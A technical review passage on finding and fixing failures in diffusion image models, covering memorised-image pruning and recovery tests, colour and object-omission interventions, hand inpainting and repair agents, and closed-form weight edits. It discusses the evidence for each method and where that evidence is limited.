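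A memorised image is a training image that the model reproduces almost exactly. It makes a good test case because the developer knows what the failure looks like and can measure it by comparing the output with the original. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates nearly the same picture with every seed when given the caption of such an image.

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for memorisation. Their method, NeMo, searches the value layers of cross-attention, which determine what each word contributes to the picture. As a quick check, it runs a single denoising step from several seeds and counts a prompt as memorised if the denoiser's changes are much more alike than they are for ordinary prompts.

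NeMo then compares each neuron's activity $a_i$ on the memorised prompt with its mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on ordinary prompts:

$$z_i = \frac{a_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

NeMo first switches off every neuron whose activation is more than 5 standard deviations from its mean. If the prompt still counts as memorised, NeMo lowers this threshold and also switches off the most active neurons, until the prompt no longer counts as memorised. This usually switches off too many neurons, so NeMo turns them back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one, and leaves off only those that would bring the copying back.

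The researchers applied NeMo to 500 prompts. To prevent exact copies, a median of 4 neurons had to be switched off, and for 28 prompts a single neuron was enough. For prompts that reproduce only part of an image, such as its layout, the median was 21. With the neurons off, the similarity between the exact copies and their originals fell from 0.83 to 0.09, where 1 means identical. Switching off random neurons in the same layers left the similarity at 0.80. Images from other prompts were hardly worse, even with 750 neurons off.

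Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, made a broader claim, that different memorised images depend on the same small set of weights. They looked in the feed-forward layers and adapted Wanda, a method for making language models smaller by removing unimportant weights. Wanda scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ as

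$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert H_j \rVert_2 ,$$

where $H_j$ is the activity of input $j$ across the memorised prompts. A large weight that receives strong input gets a high score. Chavhan and colleagues took the top 1% of weights for each output and set them to zero if they scored higher than they did for an empty prompt.

They did this separately for ten groups of ten memorised prompts and found largely the same weights each time. Pruning the weights found with one group (setting them to zero) also reduced copying for memorised prompts outside that group. In another test, they fine-tuned a model on a collection in which 100 pictures appeared 50 times each. An attack designed to extract training images recovered 8 of the 100 before pruning and none afterwards. However, the comparison with an empty prompt can't distinguish weights that help reproduce memorised images from weights that respond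 to any text, which may account for some of the overlap between groups.

### Whether the images are gone

Both methods largely stop the original caption from producing the image, but they don't establish whether the image is gone from the model or pruning has only blocked one way of reaching it. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), a group that included all the developers of NeMo, set out to answer this in *Finding Dori*.

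The DoRI test leaves the pruned weights unchanged and searches for altered text vectors that make the model reproduce the image. The vectors don't have to correspond to any real wording. An image counts as still memorised if at least one of ten seeds gives a close copy. The table shows the share of images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced.

| Images and treatment | With the original text vectors | With altered text vectors |
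|---|---|---|
| Memorised, no pruning | 98% | – |
| Memorised, after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorised, after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Not memorised, no pruning | 0% | 0% |

The results for Stable Diffusion 2.0 were similar. Altered vectors raised the share from 6% to 100% after NeMo and from 0% to 53% after Wanda. Pruning 10% of the weights with Wanda instead of 1% removed the images from version 1.4, but it also substantially damaged the model's other pictures.

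The last row of the table is important because a long enough search can make the model draw almost anything. In this model, a prompt's text vectors contain 59,136 numbers and the latent only 16,384, so the input has plenty of room to specify a picture. Kowalczuk and colleagues managed to do this with ordinary photographs, but needed about ten times as much searching as they allowed in the main test. Even pictures the model had generated itself took longer to recover than memorised ones. The test therefore measures how easily the model can be made to reproduce an image, and the 0% for other images depends on how long the researchers searched. The gap between memorised and other images is still wide enough to support their conclusion that pruning had hidden the memorised images without removing them.

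They also argue that memorisation isn't local at all, and give three reasons:

- **Text vectors:** From 100 random starting points, the search always found vectors that produced the same memorised image, and these vectors remained scattered instead of gathering in one area.
- **Activity:** With the noise fixed, the denoiser's activity differed about as much between these vectors as between the prompts for 100 different memorised images.
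- **Weights:** When they ran the two pruning methods on different vectors for the same image, the methods often selected different weights. Wanda's selections had an overlap below 0.6 in most layers, where 1 is complete agreement. NeMo's overlap was above 0.8 in every layer but the first, partly because the researchers counted a layer as complete agreement if NeMo selected nothing there.

These reasons are partly linked. A value layer multiplies the text vectors by a fixed matrix, so scattered vectors will usually cause scattered activity there, and NeMo selects neurons by that activity. The different routes might also pass through the same layer, one that neither method examines. Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only some of the layers, although the NeMo study had found that switching off convolutional neurons did not reduce copying. It is safer to conclude that these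 two methods don't find where an image is stored than to conclude that the image isn't stored in any particular place.

Training all the denoiser's weights worked much better. The researchers trained the model to produce pictures that resembled the memorised image without copying it when given altered vectors, and mixed in ordinary training pictures to preserve quality. Afterwards, the test recovered only 2% of the memorised images, and the model's FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the existing weights, failed.

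Kowalczuk and colleagues take this as evidence that the repair has to involve the whole model. But a method that can change every weight may succeed because of its changes to only some of them. LoRA restricts the form of a change more than its location, so its failure isn't conclusive either.

### What NeMo did find

NeMo's results still stand, but they don't show where an image is stored. Hintersdorf and colleagues had already suggested that the neurons they located trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net carry it out. On this reading, the neurons are a local link between a prompt and an image. The control with random neurons is evidence that this link exists, and the altered text vectors show that the model can still copy the image without it.

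Pruning may be adequate for a company whose users can only type prompts. When Kowalczuk and colleagues used an existing attack to search for real wording instead of arbitrary vectors, they recovered no images from the pruned models, although a better search over wording might still succeed. Pruning is not adequate for a developer who publishes the weights or has agreed to delete a picture.

Similarly, even if switching off a few neurons stops "press photo" from producing an agency's watermark, the model may still draw the watermark for "news agency picture". The developer has to test other prompts that used to produce it before concluding that the model can no longer draw it.

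### Reading and correcting the wrong colour

With a memorised image, the developer wants the model to stop doing something it does reliably. When a prompt for a blue pizza produces a red one, the model has to do something it usually fails to do. Ablation may therefore be less useful in the second case, and the developer has to know which change would help.

Wu and Summa found that the text encoder's output predicts which combinations of colour and object will fail. They also looked for signs of these failures inside the U-Nets of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The first half of a U-Net processes the picture at coarser and coarser resolutions, and the second half returns to finer ones. Each half consists of blocks, most of which contain several cross-attention layers.

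For each block, the researchers took the fifth of the picture that attended most to the object's word. They then measured the share $B_b$ of the colour word's attention that fell there. Their readout, diagnostic accessibility, compares this share for a common prompt $p_a$ ("red pizza") and its rare counterpart $p_s$ ("blue pizza"), averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{DA}(b) = \mathbb{E}_{(p_a,\,p_s)}\big[B_b(p_a) - B_b(p_s)\big].$$

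A positive value means the model focuses the common colour on the object more tightly than it does the rare colour. In both models, the value was highest in the deepest block of the first half, at 0.028 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.004 in SDXL.

This deep block would be the place to intervene if failures could be repaired where they are read out. Among the rare prompts, however, tighter focus in the block was associated with slightly worse colours (correlations of −0.12 and −0.24). The readout therefore separates rare prompts from common ones but is a poor guide to which rare prompts the model will draw well.

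Wu and Summa tried five types of intervention. Two used small trained networks called adapters to change the text encoder's output, either as one overall vector or word by word. The other three changed the cross-attention in one block at a time, by strengthening the colour word's attention on the object, removing it, or flattening the block's attention so that every word counted equally. They scored each picture by the share of pixels in the object's region that had the requested colour. Only 52 of the 216 rare prompts included a colour that they could score.

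As intended, the adapters made the vectors for rare prompts easier to reconstruct from the separate parts of the prompt, like those for common prompts. But the colour score didn't change on the seven prompts available for each adapter. In larger runs with 52 prompts, the overall adapters gave no significant improvement and the word-by-word ones made the colours worse.

The training goal may explain this. It rewarded vectors that a simple model could reconstruct and didn't involve the denoiser, so a vector could meet the goal and still lack whatever the denoiser needs to make a pizza blue. Wu and Summa don't claim to have identified the mechanism, and they don't rule out that larger adapters would have done better.

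They also compared an adapter with an intervention in the denoiser's cross-attention on the same prompts and seeds. The denoiser intervention raised the colour score by 2.7 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.7), while the adapter lowered it by 6.8 points (3.3 to 10.7). The comparison used only six prompts, and each method changed the score in the same direction on all of them. The resulting p-value of 0.031 is the lowest this test can produce with six prompts. The researchers had also selected the prompts using their stress index, so the effects may not be the same size on other prompts.

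### Comparing blocks

The single-block tests used all 52 prompts. The table shows the change in colour score, in percentage points, for three blocks in each model.

| Block | Strengthened, SDXL | Flattened, SDXL | Strengthened, SD 1.5 | Flattened, SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First with cross-attention | 0.0 | +2.0 | −0.3 | −22.0 |
| Deepest in the first half | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +5.8 |
| First with cross-attention in the second half | +0.6 | −13.4 | +0.8 | +2.1 |

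Strengthening the colour word's attention helped most at the start of the second half and had no detectable effect in the deep block, where the readout was highest. But the gains were under one percentage point, and none were significant after correction for multiple tests. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has seven blocks, and seven independent tests have about a 30% chance of producing at least one result significant at the 5% level by luck. A direct comparison favoured the second half over the deep block in SDXL (p = 0.003) but was inconclusive in Stable Diffusion 1.5 (p = 0.19). Removing the colour word's attention never produced a significant improvement.

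In a separate test on 220 prompts in SDXL, strengthening attention in the second half moved the background towards the requested colour as much as it moved the object. The intervention may therefore have tinted the whole picture instead of correcting the object's colour. The study gives good reason not to choose a block by its readout, but it doesn't establish that the second half is a better place to repair colours.

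Another problem with choosing a site by ablation is that a component can be necessary for correct colours without being a useful place to correct wrong ones. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, flattening the first block reduced the colour score by 22 points, so the model relies on the text information that enters there. But strengthening the colour word in that block didn't improve the score.

### When changing the text vectors helps

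The failure of the adapters might suggest that the text encoder's output is the wrong place to intervene. Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, found otherwise. They studied prompts for two objects, such as "a red book and a yellow table". For each prompt, they collected good pictures, froze the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and adjusted only the text vectors $c$ to reduce the denoising error on those pictures:

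$$c^* = \arg\min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,\varepsilon,\,t}\,\big\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Adjusting the vectors that the U-Net receives raised an automatic score for correct colours from 0.36 to 0.75, for textures from 0.43 to 0.73, and for shapes from 0.36 to 0.59. Zarei and colleagues conclude that the U-Net can draw these scenes if it receives suitable vectors. However, some of the gain may come from vectors that describe the sample pictures in more detail than the prompt does, since Kowalczuk and colleagues found that adjusted vectors can force a model to draw a particular photograph.

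A single correction that applies to every prompt is more convincing. Zarei and colleagues' method, WiCLP, replaces the vector of each word $i$ with a weighted combination of that vector and those of its $s$ neighbours on either side:

$$c'_i = W^{\top}\,[\,c_{i-s};\,\dots;\,c_{i+s}\,] + b .$$

WiCLP uses the same matrix $W$ and offset $b$ for every prompt, so it is much less able to encode individual pictures. The researchers report that it improves the colour score by 16% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 14% for version 2 and 20% for SDXL.

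WiCLP intervenes at the same site as Wu and Summa's adapters, but Zarei and colleagues trained it to reduce the denoiser's error on good pictures. This is probably why it improved the colours. Wu and Summa limit their negative result to adapters trained for easier reconstruction. They didn't test WiCLP on their own prompts, which describe one object with an unusual attribute, so the difference in prompts may also have contributed.

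Zarei and colleagues also located a fault inside the text encoder. For "a green bench and a red car", attention in the last layer of CLIP mixes a good deal of information from "green" into the vector for "car". Directly correcting this attention improved the pictures, but less than WiCLP, which leaves the faulty attention as it is and compensates for it afterwards.

Developers comparing sites for an intervention also have to consider its timing. Applying WiCLP only during the first fifth of denoising kept most of the improvement and left the model's general picture quality close to the original.

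### Choosing a site by experiment

Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit at a located component doesn't show that edits work better where the localisation is stronger, that the edit has to be made at that component, or that no other component would be a better choice. A developer can test all three by trying the same intervention at several sites, including some that the tracing method ranked low and some chosen at random. If the low-ranked sites work just as well, the tracing result doesn't help the developer choose where to edit.

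The defect rate in finished pictures is the outcome to compare, because Wu and Summa's adapters improved the internal measure without improving the colours. It is also worth trying more than one type of intervention at each site before rejecting the site. Wu and Summa's results alone might lead a developer to give up on the text vectors, although WiCLP had already succeeded there on a related problem.

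Such comparisons require many pictures. Suppose that 12% of the violinist pictures have malformed hands and that a useful repair would halve this. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at one site, the developer needs about 360 pictures with the intervention and 360 without. With six sites and a significance threshold six times as strict, each group needs about 550. Using the same seeds for every site may reduce these numbers. The developer should then test the best site again with new seeds and differently worded prompts, because the best of six results is probably partly due to luck.

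## Repairing a single picture

Comparing six possible sites for a repair inside the model can require generating several thousand pictures. Someone who needs only one good picture of the violinist can leave the model unchanged. Generating the picture again with a new seed uses the fewest resources. Steering the denoiser during generation takes more computation per picture and usually requires open weights. Redrawing only the bad region requires a way to find that region and often a separate editing model, but it is the best choice for keeping the rest of the picture.

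### Drawing again and filtering

A new seed helps if the defect appears with only some seeds. A service can draw a picture, run a detector on it, and draw again until a picture passes. If the defect rate is $d$, and the detector catches a share $s$ of defective pictures and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of sound ones, the share of defective pictures among those kept is

$$d' = \frac{d(1-s)}{d(1-s) + (1-d)(1-f)} .$$

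In an invented case, 12% of pictures are defective, and a detector catches 70% of the defective pictures and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 pictures, it passes 36 of the 120 defective ones and 792 of the 880 sound ones. The service therefore keeps 828 pictures, of which about 4.3% are defective, and generates about 1.2 pictures for each one it keeps.

Running the same detector on those 828 pictures again would achieve nothing, since the remaining defects are the ones it can't detect. It would have to catch about 93% of defects to bring the defect rate down to 1%. Filtering is also much less useful for a prompt that usually fails. At a defect rate of 80%, the same detector would leave 57% of the kept pictures defective. Starting from seeds known to be reliable for the task, as Li and colleagues did, lowers the defect rate before filtering.

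Wrongly rejecting a good picture only means generating another. The larger drawback is that a new seed also changes everything else, including the violinist's face, her pose and the position of the door.

### Steering the denoiser towards a missing object

Filtering is often wasteful when a prompt names several objects, because so many of the pictures are wrong. *Repairing Catastrophic-Neglect in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Attention-Guided Feature Enhancement* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.1 got 2.5% of pictures wrong when the prompt named one object, 50.4% with two and 86.0% with three. In over 90% of the failures, an object was missing.

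The best-known way to prevent this during drawing comes from Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*. If the prompt asks for a cat and a frog, at least one area of the picture should attend strongly to each of the two words. At each of the first 25 of 50 denoising steps, the method takes the cross-attention map $A_t^s$ for each object word $s$, smooths it, and finds its highest value. It then adjusts the latent $z_t$ to raise the value for the most neglected word:

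$$\mathcal{L} = \max_{s}\Big(1 - \max_{i} A_t^{s}(i)\Big), \qquad z_t' = z_t - \alpha_t \nabla_{z_t}\mathcal{L} ,$$

where $i$ runs over the positions in the map and $\alpha_t$ sets the size of the adjustment. The smoothing prevents a single position from satisfying the rule, because one strong position may produce only a fragment, such as an outline resembling part of an animal. At three of the steps, the method repeats the adjustment until every object word reaches a minimum value, which rises from 0.05 to 0.8.

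The method doesn't require a location for the missing frog. In one example where Stable Diffusion left the frog out, the attention map highlighted irrelevant areas, so it would have been a poor guide to where to add one.

Chefer and colleagues tested 276 prompts with 64 seeds each. For 30 of the prompts, 65 people chose the best of four sets of pictures, each made by a different method. Attend-and-Excite received 91% of the votes for pairs of animals and about 77% for the other two kinds of prompt. Ordinary Stable Diffusion received between 2% and 14%. The votes measured which method people preferred, not how often both objects appeared. Attend-and-Excite can also push the latent too far from anything the model has learned, and unusual combinations, such as an elephant with a sombrero, tended to look less realistic.

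Patcher, a method from Chang and colleagues, changes the prompt instead of the latent. It generates a picture, uses CLIP similarity to check which objects are missing, and makes their descriptions more specific. It may use a language model to produce a phrase such as "hollow-centered donut", or a dictionary of word relations to replace "bird" with "eagle". Patcher gives priority to changes that even out the attention between the missing objects and those already present. In an earlier test with manually reworded prompts, attention had become more even in 81% of the prompts that then worked, compared with 29% of those that still failed.

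The table shows the share of Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures that a majority of three people judged correct. The first set of prompts comes from the Attend-and-Excite study.

| Prompts | Original prompt | Rewriting by a language model | Attend-and-Excite | Patcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pairs | 72.4% | 84.4% | 85.4% | 96.0% |
| Two objects in a sentence | 49.6% | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.2% |
| Three objects in a sentence | 14.0% | 30.1% | 34.3% | 48.2% |

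Patcher needed 2.3 attempts on average for a successful repair, whereas Attend-and-Excite presumably had one, so some of Patcher's advantage may come from retrying. Retrying can't explain all of it, because the language model could make up to eight attempts and still did worse. It would also be useful to compare Patcher with redrawing the original prompt the same number of times. Patcher's repair can also change the request, for example from a bird to an eagle, which the user may not want.

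### Steering a diffusion transformer

Attend-and-Excite relies on the separate cross-attention layers of a U-Net. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Baek, Lew and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for diffusion transformers, where a word's vectors also take in information from the picture. The researchers trained a simple classifier for each of the 1,368 attention heads in FLUX.1-dev to predict from a word's key vector whether its object would be missing from the finished picture. The best classifier was right 91% of the time.

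Their method, Omission Signal Intervention, makes the object seem more absent than it is. For each chosen head, they subtract the average key for present objects from the average key for missing ones and scale the result to a direction $\theta$ of length 1. During the first 15 of 30 steps, they shift the key $k_c$ of the object's word in that direction:

$$k_c \leftarrow k_c + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta ,$$

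where $\sigma$ is the usual spread of keys along that direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Baek and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the exaggerated signal by drawing the object. Shifting the keys the opposite way made omissions more common.

They also tested whether it matters which heads they change. The table shows the share of correct pictures from FLUX.1-dev.

| Heads changed | Two objects | Four objects | Six objects |
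|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| The 300 with the most accurate classifiers | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 300 at random | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| The 300 with the least accurate classifiers | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| All 1,368 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Here, the heads where the failure was easiest to detect were also the best places to intervene, unlike in Wu and Summa's experiments with colours. This may be because the classifiers use the same key vectors that the intervention changes, and these vectors directly affect how much the picture attends to a word. It is less clear how much the direction of the change matters, since a random direction in the best 300 heads still raised the score for six objects from 0.18 to 0.30.

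In another test, the researchers regenerated 100 pictures that were each missing an object. Shifting the keys of the missing object's word brought the object back in 70 cases, compared with 14 when they shifted the keys of the words for objects already present. The main side effect is extra objects, so a prompt for one frog may produce two.

All of these methods need a word for whatever is missing. They are unlikely to help with the violinist's fused fingers, because the hand is there and its word may already receive plenty of attention. ASCED, which disturbs unstable regions during denoising, doesn't need such a word, but its detector is weak.

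### Redrawing a hand

The simplest local repair for a finished picture is inpainting, in which the user masks the bad region and a model redraws it to fit the surroundings. An ordinary inpainting model has no special information about how many fingers to draw. *HandCraft* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) supplies that information with a template hand.

HandCraft first runs a detector trained to draw boxes around malformed hands. A second network estimates the person's pose, including where the wrist and fingers should be. This works even on badly deformed hands because the network also uses the rest of the body. HandCraft then picks a hand template, which is a depth map recording how far each point of the hand is from the viewer. It picks the template either at random or to match the outline of the original hand, then scales, moves, rotates and if necessary mirrors it to fit the arm. Finally,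 a diffusion model redraws the area covered by either the original box or the template, using ControlNet, an add-on that makes the model follow guides such as depth maps.

The researchers tested HandCraft on 1,000 photographs in which Stable Diffusion had replaced people's hands with malformed ones. The table shows two automatic scores from 0 to 1. The first is a pose estimator's confidence in the finger positions, and the second is a classifier's confidence that the hand is not malformed. The last column shows how well each method preserved the picture outside the hand, where higher is better.

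| Method | Pose confidence | Classifier confidence | Preservation (PSNR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.68 | 0.00 | – |
| HandRefiner, an earlier method | 0.54 | 0.25 | 12.93 |
| HandCraft | 0.79 | 0.25 | 23.40 |

Seven people rated how natural the hands looked in 200 repaired pictures. Their ratings correlated at 0.82 with the classifier's confidence but only 0.44 with the pose estimator's. The classifier's confidence therefore better reflects human judgement, and on that measure HandCraft was no better than HandRefiner. A score of 0.25 also suggests that many hands still looked wrong. The researchers did not ask people to compare the pictures before and after repair.

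HandCraft's clearer advantage is that it better preserves the picture outside the hand, though not perfectly. A PSNR of 23.4 there corresponds to a typical change of about 7% of the full brightness range at each pixel. An editor can paste the original pixels back, but any mismatch then shows at the edge of the mask.

The template must be placed correctly. Without the step that moves it into position, classifier confidence fell to 0.00, and in one example a rotation error of 15 degrees visibly broke the line of the wrist. Leaving out the mirroring step hardly changed either score. Few templates may have needed mirroring, or the scores may not change when a left hand is on a right arm. The violinist is also difficult to repair because a template describes only the hand, not the bow it has to hold.

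### Finding, describing and redrawing any defect

*Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* extends this approach to defects in faces, lettering and objects, among others. A network predicts a defect map from the picture and the prompt, and the system turns the brightest areas into masks. A vision-language model then describes each defect, for example as a hand with an abnormal number of fingers. An editing tool uses the mask or the description to redraw the region, and the system checks the result for remaining defects. It usually stops after two or three rounds.

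The training and test pictures come from GenBlemish-27K, a set of 6,025 pictures from more than 20 models, in which 27,507 defects are marked. Hands account for 46.8% of the defects and faces for 15.7%. The researchers compared four editing tools with and without their system. A network trained on human ratings scored how plausible each picture looked, and the unrepaired pictures scored 44.21.

| Editing tool | Tool alone | Tool with Agentic Retoucher |
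|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Edit | 44.44 | 47.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 44.41 | 46.81 |
| FLUX Fill | 44.12 | 46.18 |
| Stable Diffusion inpainting | 45.18 | 46.71 |

Most of the tools barely changed the score on their own, so most of the gain came from the information about the defects. For this kind of repair, finding where the defect shows helps determine where to redraw. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the location from that of the written description.

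In a blind test, people preferred the repaired picture to the original 83.2% of the time and considered it worse 6.6% of the time. Only five people took part, and they compared overall impressions without counting defects.

### Repair without a mask

A mask can be wrong or leave a seam, so *GenShield* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that both reads and draws pictures to make repairs without one. The model describes what looks wrong, redraws the whole picture from that description, and checks the new version, repeating these steps until it finds nothmore to correct. About 80% of the test pictures took two rounds, and the most any picture took was six.

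To obtain training examples, the researchers had Google's Nano Banana Pro correct defective pictures from the SynthScars collection. They kept a correction if at least two of three annotators approved it, which left more than 10,000 pairs of defective and corrected pictures.

They then compared GenShield with general-purpose image editors, which take a picture and a written instruction. GPT-5.2 checked each result for faults in structure, physics (such as impossible shadows) and texture. Twenty volunteers did the same for 50 pictures. The table shows the share of these checks that found a fault, so lower is better.

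| Method | Judged by GPT-5.2 | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| GenShield, several rounds | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| GenShield, one round | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Nano Banana | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GPT-Image | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| FLUX-Pro | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Seedream | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| LEGION, a defect detector, with SDXL inpainting | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Step1X-Edit | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.53 | 0.41 |
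| BAGEL, the model GenShield builds on | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The commercial editors did much better than the open ones, and training turned the worst open editor into the best method in the table. GenShield's lead over the commercial editors is less certain. In the human test, its lead over Nano Banana was about eight of the 150 checks per volunteer. GenShield was also trained on corrected pictures from the collection that supplied the test. The comparison dates from May 2026, so it doesn't cover editors released since.

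More seriously, none of the measures compares the corrected picture with the original. An editor that replaced the violinist with a different, flawless one would score perfectly. Even the automatic quality scores used the same prompt for every picture, "A picture taken by a camera."

Editors can also fail to carry out an instruction. *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that FLUX Kontext, an open editor, sometimes struggles with complex edits, and that raising the guidance strength doesn't help. A user may therefore have to reword the request or mark the region by hand.

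### How local repairs fail

A defect has to be detected before it can be repaired. In the invented case, the detector misses 36 of the 120 defective pictures, and these go out unrepaired. GenShield has a similar weakness, because it stops when its own diagnosis finds nothing wrong. If the system in the invented case redraws the hand in the other 84 pictures, it has to succeed about 91% of the time to match the 4.3% that filtering achieves. This assumes that it doesn't damage the 88 sound pictures the detector also flags. Local repair makes sense mainly because it keeps the picture, so if it doesn't matter which violinist is shown, drawing a new picture would probably work better.

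The new hand can also have the same fault as the old one. Qin and colleagues needed malformed hands in known positions to train their detector, and they got them without deliberately changing the model's attention, as ArtiAgent does. They masked the hands in real photographs, had Stable Diffusion redraw them with the prompt "hands", and picked out 60,000 pictures with clearly malformed results. A user who masks the violinist's fingers and asks the same model to try again is doing much the same thing. The repair is more likely to work if it adds information, such as a template, or uses a better model.

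Some repairs introduce a new defect at the edge of the mask. Qin and colleagues reduce this risk by redrawing areas of slightly different sizes and keeping the result that scores best. Redrawing the whole picture avoids the edge but risks changing parts that were fine. Xu and colleagues had annotators check Nano Banana Pro's corrections for faults including changed identities, lost detail, new defects, seams and incomplete repairs. HandCraft works only on the hand, which limits changes to the person's face, but a randomly chosen template can change the gesture. The user therefore has to compare the repaired picture with the original as well as check that the defect has gone.

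### Why the defect rate stays the same

None of these repairs changes the weights of the model that generated the picture. If 12% of its pictures of the violinist have malformed hands, the next 1,000 will contain about 120 more, however many the user has already repaired. Filtering or steering can lower the rate among the pictures people see, but it requires extra computation for every picture, and anyone who uses the model without it gets the original defect rate.

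Defect maps can also guide training. *Refining Visual Artifacts in Diffusion Models via Explainable AI-based Flaw Activation Maps* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to distinguish real pictures from generated ones, and maps the areas that contribute most to a picture being classified as generated. During the later part of the diffusion model's training, the method adds extra noise in those areas and strengthens the attention to them. The trained model then generates pictures in the usual way, without a map.

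Lee and colleagues' method improved FID by 27.3% on flowers, 6.9% on faces and 3.7% for Stable Diffusion, where they used only the attention part. It also improved a model that fills in masked areas of faces, lowering FID from 11.22 to 10.36 for wide masks. But they average the maps over a batch of pictures, so the training responds to where flaws tend to occur in the frame rather than to the defect in any one picture. The classifier may also react to textures that no person would notice. They did not count defects before and after, so the better FID doesn't show that malformed hands or any other defects became rarer.

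## Repairing the model so that the defect stops recurring

To lower the defect rate for everyone who uses the model, a developer has to change its weights. If tracing has identified a component, the developer can use a formula to calculate its new weights. If a detector can mark the defect in pictures, the developer can train the model further and penalise the marked regions. If the fault lies in the training data, the developer can correct the data and train the model on it again.

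### Calculating new weights

A closed-form edit changes one matrix of weights so that a chosen input gives a different output. Suppose that a matrix $W_0$ receives a vector $k$ for "Van Gogh" and turns it into an output that leads to his style. The developer wants $k$ to give $v$, the output for an ordinary painting, and wants everything else to stay the same. For a list of such pairs, the best compromise is the matrix $W$ that minimises

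$$\sum_i \lVert W k_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W_0 \rVert^2 .$$

The first term measures how far the outputs are from their targets and the second how far the weights have moved, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_i (W k_i - v_i)k_i^{\top} + \lambda (W - W_0) = 0 .$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W$ on one side gives the solution, where $I$ is the identity matrix:

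$$W = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top} + \lambda W_0\Big)\Big(\sum_i k_i k_i^{\top} + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} .$$

In two dimensions, one can work this out by hand. Let $W_0 = I$, so that every output equals its input, and take $k = (1,0)$, $v = (0,1)$ and $\lambda = 1$. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

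The new matrix sends $k$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$, halfway to the target, and leaves $(0,1)$ unchanged. But it also sends $(0.8, 0.6)$, which nobody asked to change, to $(0.4, 1.0)$. With a single pair, the shift for any input $x$ is

$$Wx - W_0x = \frac{k^{\top}x}{\lVert k\rVert^2 + \lambda}\,(v - W_0k) ,$$

so every input that overlaps with $k$ moves in proportion to the overlap. A smaller $\lambda$ brings $k$ closer to its target (91% of the way at $\lambda = 0.1$) but also moves the overlapping inputs further.

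The developer can protect an input by adding it to the list with its present output as the target. Protecting $(0.8, 0.6)$ cuts its shift from 0.4 to about 0.24 in each coordinate. But the edit then moves the output for $k$ only 40% of the way to its target. It also slightly shifts the output for $(0,1)$, which the first version left unchanged.

### What closed-form edits have changed

DiffQuickFix applies this formula to one matrix in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The matrix produces the output of the first self-attention layer, which causal tracing had identified. Basu and colleagues used it to remove five artists' styles and five objects, such as Snoopy, and to update five facts. An edit takes under a second and needs no pictures. The researchers report results comparable to fine-tuning the U-Net, at about 1,000 times the speed.

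One test updated a fact by replacing a US president with his successor. The CLIP-Score between the pictures and the old president's name fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for his successor's name rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Another test removed the styles of 50 artists at once, which lowered the score for the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21.

When the researchers applied the same edit to the other self-attention layers of the text encoder, the model still drew what it had drawn before. Tracing had therefore found the right layer for this edit, unlike in Hase and colleagues' experiments, where edits worked at almost every layer. One possible reason is that the edit changes only the vector at the last word of the name, and in later layers the vectors for the words after it may already contain the information.

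To look for side effects, the researchers removed one concept and prompted the model for the others, such as Monet's style after removing Van Gogh's. The CLIP-Scores hardly changed, so the pictures still matched their prompts, but CLIP-Score would probably not detect a small loss of quality, such as slightly worse hands.

The edits also missed some prompts they should have affected. "Starry Night painting" still produced Van Gogh's style, since it shares no words with his name. After an edit that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in views of Paris. Basu and colleagues point out that the U-Net can still draw concepts that were edited out of the text encoder, so a carefully constructed prompt might bring them back. Pruning to remove memorised images had the same weakness.

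LocoEdit, from Basu and colleagues' later study, applies the formula to the key and value matrices of the few cross-attention layers that LocoGen identifies. It worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, OpenJourney and SDXL. It updated facts about equally well on all four, but removing a style lowered the CLIP-Score less on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL than on the other two. Editing only the located layers gave better results than editing every cross-attention layer.

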